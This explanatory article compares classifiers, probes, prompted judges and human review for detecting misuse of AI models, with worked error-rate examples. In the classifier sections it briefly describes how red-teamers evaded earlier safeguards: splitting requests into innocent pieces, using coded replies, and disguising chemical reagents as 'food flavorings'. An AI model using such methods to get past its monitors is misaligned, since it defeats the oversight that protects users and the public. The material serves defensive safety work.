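# Detecting harmful use of AI models: fine-tuned classifiers, prompted judges and human reviewers compared

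## What misuse detectors do and how their errors are counted

Misuse detection means checking conversations with an AI model for uses that the model's developer forbids, such as help with weapons, malware or fraud. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI set out the forbidden uses in a written policy and train their models to refuse them. This training is imperfect, and some users find a jailbreak, an input written to make a model give help that it would normally refuse. Developers therefore also monitor conversations separately. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists such monitoring as one of five current safeguards, alongside filtering of training data, post-training, access control and evaluation before release.

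A detector is anything that labels a conversation as harmful or harmless. It may be a classifier trained on labelled examples, a language model prompted with the written policy, or a person who reads the conversation.

### What detectors check, and what follows a label

The simplest detectors check only the user's request. They can act before the model replies, but they have to predict what the reply will contain. Checking the reply avoids this prediction, but some replies look innocent unless they are read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how red-teamers (people authorised to attack a safeguard in order to measure it) used such replies to get past an earlier Anthropic system, which had one classifier for requests and another that saw only replies. The researchers then tried a single classifier that evaluates the reply together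 with the conversation before it. Red-teamers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system; they found 2 in 226,000 on the new one. Two is too few to give a reliable ratio, but the improvement has a clear explanation, since the new classifier can read each reply alongside the request. The usual unit of detection is now the exchange, meaning the user's input and the model's reply, in the context of the conversation.

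Some misuse is invisible even at that level. A thousand requests for political posts from one account may be an influence operation, even if each request is ordinary. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method for such cases, hierarchical summarization, which condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses the summaries together. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether repeated jailbreak attempts suggest intent.

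A label's effect depends on how the developer uses it. In real-time blocking, the system stops a reply before or while the user receives it. Steering is a milder option. When a classifier suspects a request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. After-the-fact monitoring labels exchanges once they are over, and any consequences apply to the account. Anthropic's guide for outside developers combines blocking and monitoring by suggesting that services block high-risk queries automatically and send users with many medium-risk queries to human review. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Microsoft emails the customer and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem before it suspends access.

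Account bans are the most visible result of misuse detection. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These figures don't give an error rate for misuse detection, because Anthropic also bans accounts for terms-of-service violations and for sign-ups from unsupported locations, and there were only about 3.5 appeals for every hundred bans. The harm from a wrong ban depends on how many services it cuts off. When a developer lost an entire Google account in November 2026 while trying to use one of the company's AI tools, others began to ask whether they could lose their email by using Gemini. According to Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026), Google blamed its anti-hijacking system and said that misuse of Gemini disables only that service, after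 a warning.

### Three detectors and five yardsticks

A fine-tuned classifier is a model whose weights a developer has trained on labelled examples to output a harm score for each new exchange. Many are small language models. The smallest kind, the linear probe, takes as input the internal activations of the guarded model (the model whose conversations the detector checks). These activations are intermediate numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. Both kinds of classifier learn the policy only from the labelled examples.

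A prompted judge is a language model that receives the policy text and the exchange at run time and returns a verdict. It needs no extra training, and a developer can change the policy by editing the text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes such judges as simple to set up but usually slower and more expensive to run than trained classifiers.

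Human reviewers label exchanges, either to enforce the policy or to produce data for training and testing the other detectors. According to the Forum's report, people may be better at judging ambiguous cases and, for the near term, harder to exploit, but human review is inherently slow.

Almost no large service relies on just one of these methods. Anthropic describes its classifiers as prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models that work alongside human review, and OpenAI (2025) also combines automated systems with reviewers. Microsoft explains the order of the steps most fully. Classifiers flag harmful content, a language model reviews a sample of what they flag, and an authorised employee may look when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. Microsoft also runs a separate real-time filter on prompts and replies. A cascade is an arrangement in which a detector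 that needs few resources checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

Five criteria help in choosing between detectors. Expressiveness is how complicated and context-dependent a rule the detector can apply. Latency is the time between an exchange and its label. Cost is what the developer spends, on computing or wages, for each exchange checked. Privacy exposure is how much of users' conversations the detector reveals to people or systems that would not otherwise have access to them. Exploitability is how easily someone who knows or guesses how the detector works can get a harmful exchange past it.

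### Counting errors

Most automated detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags an exchange. Lowering it catches more harm and also flags more harmless exchanges. Three measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the detector flags.
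- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are in fact harmful.

A detector can score cases accurately and still perform poorly if its threshold is badly placed. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, a commissioned test of a commercial text-safety service, found that the service's risk score for gambling harm ranked every harmful English case above every harmless one. The service's rule for recommending action still missed 14.4% of the harmful cases. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, the researchers tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall on a set of jailbreaks, subject to ceilings on false positives. One ceiling allowed false positives to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

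Recall and the false positive rate each concern one group of exchanges, harmful or harmless. Precision mixes the groups, so it also depends on how many of each there are:

precision = (recall × harmful exchanges) ÷ (recall × harmful exchanges + false positive rate × harmless exchanges)

When harmful use is rare, a detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can still have low precision. For example, if 100 of a service's 10 million daily exchanges are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate will flag 90 of them, along with about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges. Its precision is therefore about 0.9%, and reviewers will find about 111 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

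| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% multiplies precision by nine, while perfect recall would add ten correct flags and raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The fallacy in the title is judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful.

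Precision also falls in tests of real detectors as attacks become rarer. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one fine-tuned classifier for prompt injections (instructions planted in text to hijack a model) has a precision of 89% when one input in ten is an attack, 43% at one in a hundred, and 7% at one in a thousand. At the imagined service's rate of one harmful exchange in 100,000, the same classifier's precision would be less than 0.1%.

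How common harm is depends on the rule. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, before any other safeguard acted. That leaves roughly one violation in 2,100 outputs. At that rate the imagined service would have about 4,700 harmful exchanges a day, and the detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would reach a precision of about 30%. Precision is higher here only because harassment is much more common than the harm in the earlier example. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, since developers seldom know the true one. It also suggests that checking only at high-value decision points can raise precision, because attacks make up a larger share of the cases there.

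Counting flags by account can help for a similar reason. Suppose the 10 million exchanges come from 500,000 accounts with 20 each, and ten of those accounts produce the 100 harmful exchanges. If false flags fell at random, only about 94 innocent accounts a day would collect two or more, while nearly all ten harmful accounts would. About one in ten of the accounts with two or more flags would then be harmful, whereas fewer than one in a hundred individual flags pointed to a harmful exchange. In practice, false flags do not fall at random, because some innocent users trigger them repeatedly. A toxicologist, for example, may set off the same detector every working day.

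Published figures suggest that working systems now refuse or flag few enough exchanges to make blocking practical. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that the later system flagged 0.05% of live traffic over a month in which they recorded its labels without acting on them. On the imagined service, with its 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 5,000 flags a day, and at most 2% of them could be right even with perfect recall. Wrongly blocking 5,000 replies a day would be a nuisance in one exchange in 2,000, but wrongly closing 5,000 accounts a day would be unacceptable.

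A false positive rate depends on what counts as a flag. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a single run of one system has a false positive rate of 11.70% and a recall of 94.77% if sending an input to a reviewer counts as catching it, and 1.51% and 0.80% if it does not. The system sent 68.5% of the test traffic to a reviewer, a workload that neither pair of figures shows.

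Small samples also make it hard to show that a false positive rate is low. Tuzhykov found no false positives in three of six English categories, but each had only a little over a hundred harmless cases, so the statistical upper limit on the rate was still 3.2%. On the imagined service, a 3.2% rate would mean 320,000 false flags a day. By the same formula, a tester would need about 3,800 harmless cases without a single flag to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and ten times as many for 0.01%. Most of the false positives in that test came from harmless messages built to resemble harmful ones, and none came from the 99 unrelated everyday messages, so a deliberately hard test set can overstate the rate on ordinary traffic.

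### Where the labels come from

All these measures require knowing which exchanges are harmful, and in practice that knowledge comes from other detectors. Cunningham and colleagues trained their linear probe on scores from a larger fine-tuned classifier, and found that labels from their synthetic-data pipeline worked about as well. They then used language models with written rubrics to grade whether an attack had succeeded. When Anthropic evaluates a new model for safety, Claude models grade the responses and people check the grades. People also audit the detectors already in use, according to *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic page on its enforcement work.

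Mistakes in the labels can distort a detector's score. Tuzhykov had language models write all the test cases and a judge from a different model family label them without seeing the intended answer. On the first pass, the judge labelled as harmful 38 of 71 cases that one model had written to be harmless, so Tuzhykov tightened the instructions and generated the cases again. Without that check, a detector would have scored worse for correctly flagging those messages. Label errors matter more as detectors improve. If reviewers wrongly label one in a thousand harmless exchanges as harmful, their labels cannot establish that a detector's false positive rate is one in ten thousand.

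Recall is even harder to measure on live traffic. Reviewers can measure precision by reading the flagged exchanges, but the harm the detector missed is in exchanges nobody reads. On the imagined service, that is 10 harmful exchanges among nearly 10 million, so a reviewer sampling at random would have to read about a million, on average, to find one. Developers therefore estimate recall on test sets, and the estimate varies with the source of the test cases. The service that Tuzhykov examined caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Claude and 67.9% of those written by Qwen, a model family held back as a control. The control had only 28 harmful cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 82%, but even the top of that range is below the result on Claude's cases.

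## Fine-tuned classifiers

To build a fine-tuned classifier, a developer chooses a base model, gathers labelled exchanges, trains the model on them and sets a threshold for its scores. The base model is usually a language model already trained on a large body of text, so the labelled exchanges only need to teach it the policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, who developed the first Constitutional Classifiers, got better results from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had not been trained as an assistant, even though assistant training teaches a model to refuse many harmful requests. They suspect that this training builds in a different definition of harm. An assistant might treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, for example, while their policy covered only chemical weapons. Larger base models also made better classifiers, especially on difficult material. The Haiku classifiers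 wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry exam questions but 26% of graduate-level ones.

The labels can come from people or from other models. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) used several attack techniques to put about 10,000 prompts to 16 language models, and had seven automated judges vote on each of the 563,216 replies. The judges agreed only a little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). To get a cleaner training set, the researchers kept only the replies that either no judge or at least five judges had called harmful. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.8. Agreement was bound to rise because the filter removed disputed replies, and a classifier trained on the rest gets few examples of the borderline cases it will have to classify in use.

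During training, the classifier gives each exchange a probability p of being harmful, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy. The penalty is −ln(p) if the exchange is labelled harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is labelled harmless. For an exchange labelled harmful, the penalty is 0.02 when p = 98% and 3.9 when p = 2%. Training can take little computing power. Astroware AI trained the smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier whose weights anyone can download, on 1.2 million prompts in eight hours with two H100 chips.

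The resulting probabilities are too high for real traffic because harm is much more common in the training data. About 35% of HaloGuard's examples are harmful, compared with one exchange in 100,000 on the imagined service. Developers correct for this by using ordinary conversations to set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that puts the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. Nobody has to label the sample, because even if every refusal were a mistake, the false positive rate could hardly exceed 0.1%. The refusal rate can differ on other traffic. One classifier set in this way refused 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each category of harm, so a service can be stricter about weapons than about legal advice, for example.

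### Encoders, label-writing models and probes

Fine-tuned classifiers take three main forms. One is the encoder, which reads the whole text in one pass and outputs a score. It represents each token (a word or piece of a word) using the tokens on both sides, so the end of a message can change how it represents the beginning. Jeon and colleagues argue that this suits a task that requires reading but no writing. An encoder works less well on a reply that is still being generated, because each new token changes the representations of all the earlier ones and the encoder has to start again.

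A language model fine-tuned to output a label processes text from left to right, like the chatbot it monitors. The developer puts the exchange into a template with a request for a verdict and trains the model to continue with the right one. HaloGuard chooses among 75 labels that combine a verdict with a category, so a service can block one kind of request and send another to a reviewer. Anthropic's first input classifier also predicted a label. For replies, Sharma, Tong and colleagues instead used a value head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal state into a score at every token. Predicting a label was more accurate in their tests, even for replies, but the value head made it easier to score a reply while the user was receiving it.

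A linear probe uses the guarded model's activations and needs no language model of its own. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. In the simplest, the probe averages this sum over all the tokens, and the service compares the average with a threshold. This takes thousands of times less computation than running even a small separate classifier. Google has put more elaborate probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

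A classifier can also be partly separate from the model it guards. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of a large model and shared the other layers with the guarded model. This detector did about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter as much computation as the guarded model.

### Training data from a written constitution

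Harmful exchanges are too rare to collect in large numbers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The imagined service has 100 harmful exchanges a day, so it would need 350 days to produce 35,000, and someone would have to find them among 3.5 billion exchanges.

Anthropic generates the examples instead, starting from a constitution, which is a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma, Tong and colleagues published forbids content about acquiring and producing restricted chemicals, for example, and permits school chemistry, common medicines, cleaning products and much else. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, writes prompts for each category and then both harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model removes any refusals.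 The researchers then create more examples by translating or paraphrasing the existing ones, changing the system prompt, or rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, sometimes combining several of these changes. Finally, they add a large pool of harmless prompts and replies from contractors, not from users' conversations.

Generating examples to fit a chosen label largely replaces hand labelling. The developer asks for a harmful or harmless example and labels the result accordingly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a similar method for sorting Portuguese legal notices, in which code derives the labels from a specification and the system then generates text to match. People still decide what counts as harmful, but they do so once, in the constitution, rather than for each example.

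When Sharma, Tong and colleagues added examples generated from the permitted side of the constitution to the general pool of harmless training examples, robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 40%. The likely reason is that a classifier with little training on harmless chemistry gives it high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false positives down, and more attacks then score below it. The permitted list includes crimes such as phishing and counterfeiting because this classifier only has to detect chemical weapons.

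Generated data also reflect the faults of the model that wrote them. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse, and those refusals are mislabelled if they are recorded as harmful replies. HaloGuard's developers found a Swahili refusal that had passed their English-language filter and been labelled a harmless prompt. Generated prompts also tend to be tidier and more explicit than the ones people type, so a classifier can learn the generator's style instead of the policy. To prevent this, HaloGuard's developers give the generator a real prompt to imitate each time. When they translated only the harmful examples, the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

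Their main remedy for such shortcuts is to write a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt. The counterpart covers the same topic in much the same vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as history, law or journalism, so sensitive words alone cannot separate the two. Both prompts must go into the same part of the data, because a classifier trained on one and tested on the other could score higher by recognising the topic.

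*Narrow Decision Models* describes a more direct check. The developers train a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as text length or the presence of a phrase. If this classifier predicts the labels better than chance, the data contain a shortcut. The developers also plant shortcuts to confirm that the test can detect them.

HaloGuard's results suggest that training on generated data can work well. On average across seven public benchmarks, its smaller version outscored open classifiers more than 30 times its size. However, its generator imitated real prompts, some of which came from the training portions of four of those benchmarks, so the tests probably resembled its training data more than a new service's traffic would.

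Attacks are harder to generate well than requests. For their first system, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had a model invent new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones, which improved the classifiers. They left such data out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples that came with the attacks were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

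### Input, output and exchange classifiers

Anthropic's first system used an input classifier to check the user's prompt and an output classifier to check the reply. Because the output classifier checked the reply alone, it could not interpret one written in a code that the user had set up earlier. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up such a code, whatever the subject.

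Red-teamers still found two ways through. They could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces that the model put together only when it replied, or get the model to disguise the reply itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) mentions replies that called chemical reagents "food flavorings". Both methods tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues took the gap between these two results as a warning that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

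They therefore replaced the pair with the single classifier described earlier, which they call an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then rescores the conversation as each batch of new tokens arrives. A scattered request often becomes detectable once the model starts to reassemble it. The change needed no new training method, because an ordinary input classifier worked as an exchange classifier when the researchers gave it the growing conversation. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing than the old pair, but the later cascade saved more than that increase.

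### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Chatbots usually show a reply while they are still writing it, so a classifier that blocks in real time has to judge unfinished text. In streaming classification, the classifier updates its score as tokens arrive, and the service stops the reply once the score passes the threshold. By then, the user may already have seen harmful text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues replayed about 10,000 jailbreak attempts against their chemical-weapons classifiers. In 1.17% of the attempts, the part of the reply that a user would already have seen was harmful.

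Training a streaming classifier is difficult because the label describes the whole exchange, while the classifier has to score every token. A harmful exchange may open with the same few sentences as a harmless one. If every token counts equally in training, and an opening appears equally often under both labels, the classifier is trained to give that opening a 50% probability of harm, even though the opening is harmless and should score close to zero.

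Cunningham and colleagues solved this for their linear probe with two changes to its training. The probe starts from a score for each token t:

s(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

Here ψ(t) is a single list of the guarded model's activations at that token, from all its layers. W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The function σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s)) turns a score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes a probability of 50%.

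The first change is to average the scores over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

m(t) = [s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − M + 1)] ÷ M

The researchers used M = 16, so a jump at one token moves the average by only a sixteenth of its size, and the average becomes high only if the signs of harm persist.

The second change is to weight the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe rates the text at that point:

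loss = Σ w(t) × BCE(y, σ(m(t)))

w(t) = exp(m(t) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(m(u) ÷ τ)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy penalty described earlier, and y labels the whole exchange as harmful (1) or harmless (0). Both sums run over every token from the Mth onwards, with u standing for each token in turn, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest averages.

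For example, a harmful exchange might have five tokens, the first three of which are a harmless opening. Setting M = 1 keeps the arithmetic short, because each average is then the token's own score.

| Token | Score | Probability of harm | Penalty | Weight | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
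| 4 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.119 | 0.0151 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.880 | 0.0160 |

The weighted penalties add up to a loss of 0.035. If all five tokens counted equally, the loss would be 2.44, and 99% of it would come from the opening. Training would then raise the opening's score, even though the probe had rated it correctly.

With this weighting, the loss is still high if the probe gives every token in a harmful exchange a low score. If all five tokens of this harmful exchange scored −4, each would have a weight of 0.2 and the loss would be 4.02. A single false alarm also produces a high loss. In a harmless exchange with four tokens at −4 and one at 4, the high-scoring token gets almost all the weight, and the loss is 4.01, compared with 0.82 under equal weights. This heavy penalty suits streaming, where a single high score is enough to cut off a reply.

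On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the averaging and the weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. Much wider windows made the probe worse. In deployment, the probe replaces the window with a running average, which blends each new score into the previous average, so the system stores only one number. The researchers did not train with the running average, so the deployed probe smooths its scores a little differently than it did in training.

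Another solution is to correct the labels. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier on the guarded model's last layer. Each token starts with the label of its whole text. During training, the label gradually shifts towards the class, safe or unsafe, whose typical activations are closer to the token's own. On 30 conversations that people had labelled token by token, the classifier labelled about 78% of tokens correctly, compared with only 65% for calling every token unsafe.

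Long inputs cause further problems for probes. If a probe averages over a whole document, a short harmful passage hardly changes the result. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such a probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, and that using the highest value of a running average largely fixed this. Kramár and colleagues tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. After training on short inputs, these probes flagged too many long, harmless inputs. They got better results by using only the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest average in any ten-token window. Training on long inputs would also have helped, but would have cost more than ten times as much.

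### Changing the rule

A fine-tuned classifier stores its policy in its weights, so to change what it blocks, a developer has to revise the constitution, generate new examples, retrain the classifier and set the threshold again. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did all of this when they moved from their first policy, on weapons of mass destruction in general, to the one on chemical weapons. They repeated the process for smaller corrections. When a classifier refused too many harmless requests of one kind, they added that kind to the permitted list and retrained the classifier.

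The cycle is much faster with a constitution than with examples collected and labelled by hand, and training can be quick, as with HaloGuard, which took eight hours. The developer also has to test the retrained classifier, because retraining can change verdicts that the new rule wasn't meant to affect. Sharma, Tong and colleagues recommend comparing each new version with earlier ones, since a classifier can improve overall and still become weaker against one type of jailbreak.

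Developers can adjust a classifier in some ways without retraining it, but these adjustments do not give it a new policy. Moving a threshold makes the classifier stricter or more lenient about everything the threshold covers. With a probe, a developer can also append a question to the input asking whether the text is harmful, before the probe reads the activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that such a question consistently improves the detection of malicious requests. Most of the improvement in ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones remained even when the question named no real criterion, though naming one did help at low false positive rates. Rewording the question is therefore unlikely to teach a trained probe a different policy.

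Developers may need to retrain a classifier even when the policy stays the same. Jeon and colleagues point out that developers have to keep fine-tuning label-writing classifiers as attack styles change. A probe's weights also fit the activations of only one model, so a developer who replaces the guarded model has to train a new probe.

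## Prompted language-model judges

To use a prompted judge, a developer gives a language model the policy, the exchange and a question, such as whether the exchange breaks the policy. The model's answer becomes the label. Any capable language model can serve as the judge. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, simply asking general-purpose models whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialised detectors on the market.

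### From policy to verdict

A policy for a judge usually covers what to flag, what to leave alone and what form the answer should take. A games company with a support chatbot might write this one:

> Flag an exchange if the chatbot explains how to cheat in one of our games, for example with aiming software or by exploiting a bug. Do not flag cheats that work only in single-player mode. Answer with a verdict, the rule you applied and a one-sentence reason.

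Suppose a user asks how to get unlimited gold in the offline campaign, and the chatbot explains a console command. The judge might return:

```
{
  "violation": false,
  "rule": "single-player exception",
  "reason": "The command changes only the user's own offline game."
}
```

Software can act on the first two fields, and a person checking the verdict can read the third. If the company deletes the exception, the judge should classify the same exchange as a violation on its next run, without retraining.

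The quickest way to get a score from a judge is to ask for a one-word answer and look at the probabilities the model gives to the possible next words:

score = P(harmful) ÷ [P(harmful) + P(harmless)]

If the model gives "harmful" a probability of 24% and "harmless" 56%, with the remaining 20% spread over other words, the score is 24 ÷ 80, or 30%. The developer can then set a threshold, as with a classifier. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) applied a similar score to small open models, which judged their own unfinished replies every 32 tokens. The scores separated harmful from harmless text even though the models had not been trained for the task. They did so reasonably well even for a version of Llama without extensive safety training.

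A judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a label, working through the exceptions one by one so that the label can depend on what it finds. This takes more time and computing. It also tends to make the label's probability less useful as a score, because the reasoning has usually determined the label before the model writes it. A developer who wants to rank cases can ask for a severity or priority score in the output.

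### Judges trained to follow any policy

Some developers train models specifically to apply whatever policy they are given. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. Each takes a policy and some content (a user's message, a reply or a whole chat) and produces its reasoning and a conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the models have three levels of reasoning effort and support structured output like the example above.

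The gpt-oss-safeguard models are open versions of an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label content under written policies, rewarding it for matching the correct judgements of human experts. This taught the model how to apply a policy, so OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Developers can also share policies, since they are text. OpenAI released a set of teen safety policies, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

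In one internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. Both open models did better than GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI describes as larger. On ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot queries, the open models did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on "tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples" can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. The same announcement recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for highly nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle badly. The two recommendations are compatible if the choice depends mainly on the supply of good labels. A judge is most useful when a harm is new or examples are scarce. With enough reliable labels, a classifier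 can learn how to treat borderline cases that the written policy leaves open. Developers can generate tens of thousands of examples, but the labels are not always of high quality.

Some judges save time by giving the verdict first. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model from Alibaba whose first output token is a risk category. The service compares the probability of that token with a threshold for the category. For example, if the first token stands for malicious code and has a probability of 70%, and the threshold is 60%, the service treats the text as unsafe. It can stop there or let the model write an explanation for a reviewer.

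An explanation that comes after the label cannot change it. The developers argue that training the model to produce both still helps, because it encourages labels that the model can justify coherently. But a reviewer should treat the explanation as a justification of the label, since it may not show how the model chose that label.

YuFeng-XGuard has 28 built-in risk categories, and the prompt gives only their names because the model learned the definitions in training. An operator can also add a category, or widen or narrow an existing one, by describing the change in the prompt. To teach the model to follow these changes, the developers had another model write new rules for labelled texts. Some rules kept the original label, and others reversed it, for example by banning a text previously labelled harmless. The model therefore can't determine the right label from the text alone and has to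 use the rule. The developers then generated a fresh verdict from each text and rule, and discarded the example if a separate verifier model disagreed.

The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter version on two benchmarks they had created. One introduced new rules for an online shop, and the other widened or narrowed existing categories. The comparison included Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models, with and without written reasoning.

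| Judge | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 72% | 92% | 95% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |

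On the new rules, reasoning raised the smaller Qwen3 model's recall from 32% to 86%. YuFeng-XGuard came close to that without reasoning, probably because it had been trained on similar rule changes. The comparison somewhat favours YuFeng-XGuard, both because of that training and because its developers built the tests.

Every judge did worse on the changed categories, where between 35% and 50% of the flags were on content that the revised rule allowed. This may be because the models kept applying a broader definition of a category after the prompt had narrowed it. Developers therefore still need to test a policy after editing it, even though the edit requires no retraining.

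More reasoning does not always improve a judge's verdicts. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on five public benchmarks and a set of policies they had written themselves. The model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.5% at low reasoning effort, 90.0% at medium and 82.0% at high.

Their own judge, AdaGuard, takes a list of policies and gives a verdict on each, deciding each time whether to reason first. To train this decision, the researchers compared the model's verdict after reasoning with one made on the same case without reasoning. The reward was highest, at 1.5 points, when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, and the penalty was largest, at 1.25 points, when reasoning overturned a correct one. AdaGuard averaged 90.3% when it chose whether to reason, 89.7% when it always reasoned and 89.3% when it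 never did. These differences are small, so the main benefit of letting the model choose is that it can skip some of the reasoning.

### Self-assessment

A separate judge has to process the whole conversation before labelling it. Anthropic avoids this step by having Claude label its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls this method self-assessment. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority for human review and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

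As a language model writes, it keeps intermediate results for all the text so far in the KV cache. Self-assessment reuses this cache, so Claude only has to process the new instruction and write a few more tokens. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), puts the output at about ten tokens and the added computing at less than 2%. Ten tokens would leave little room for even a one-sentence explanation, so Claude presumably does not write one every time. The user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment, and neither is included in the rest of the conversation.

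At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

If the same false positive rate applied to single exchanges, the imagined service would have about 100,000 false flags a day, far too many for people to read. Anthropic reduces the number by grouping flags. According to 凤凰网, its system sorts them by organisation every night and sends the safety team any account with several high-priority flags in one day.

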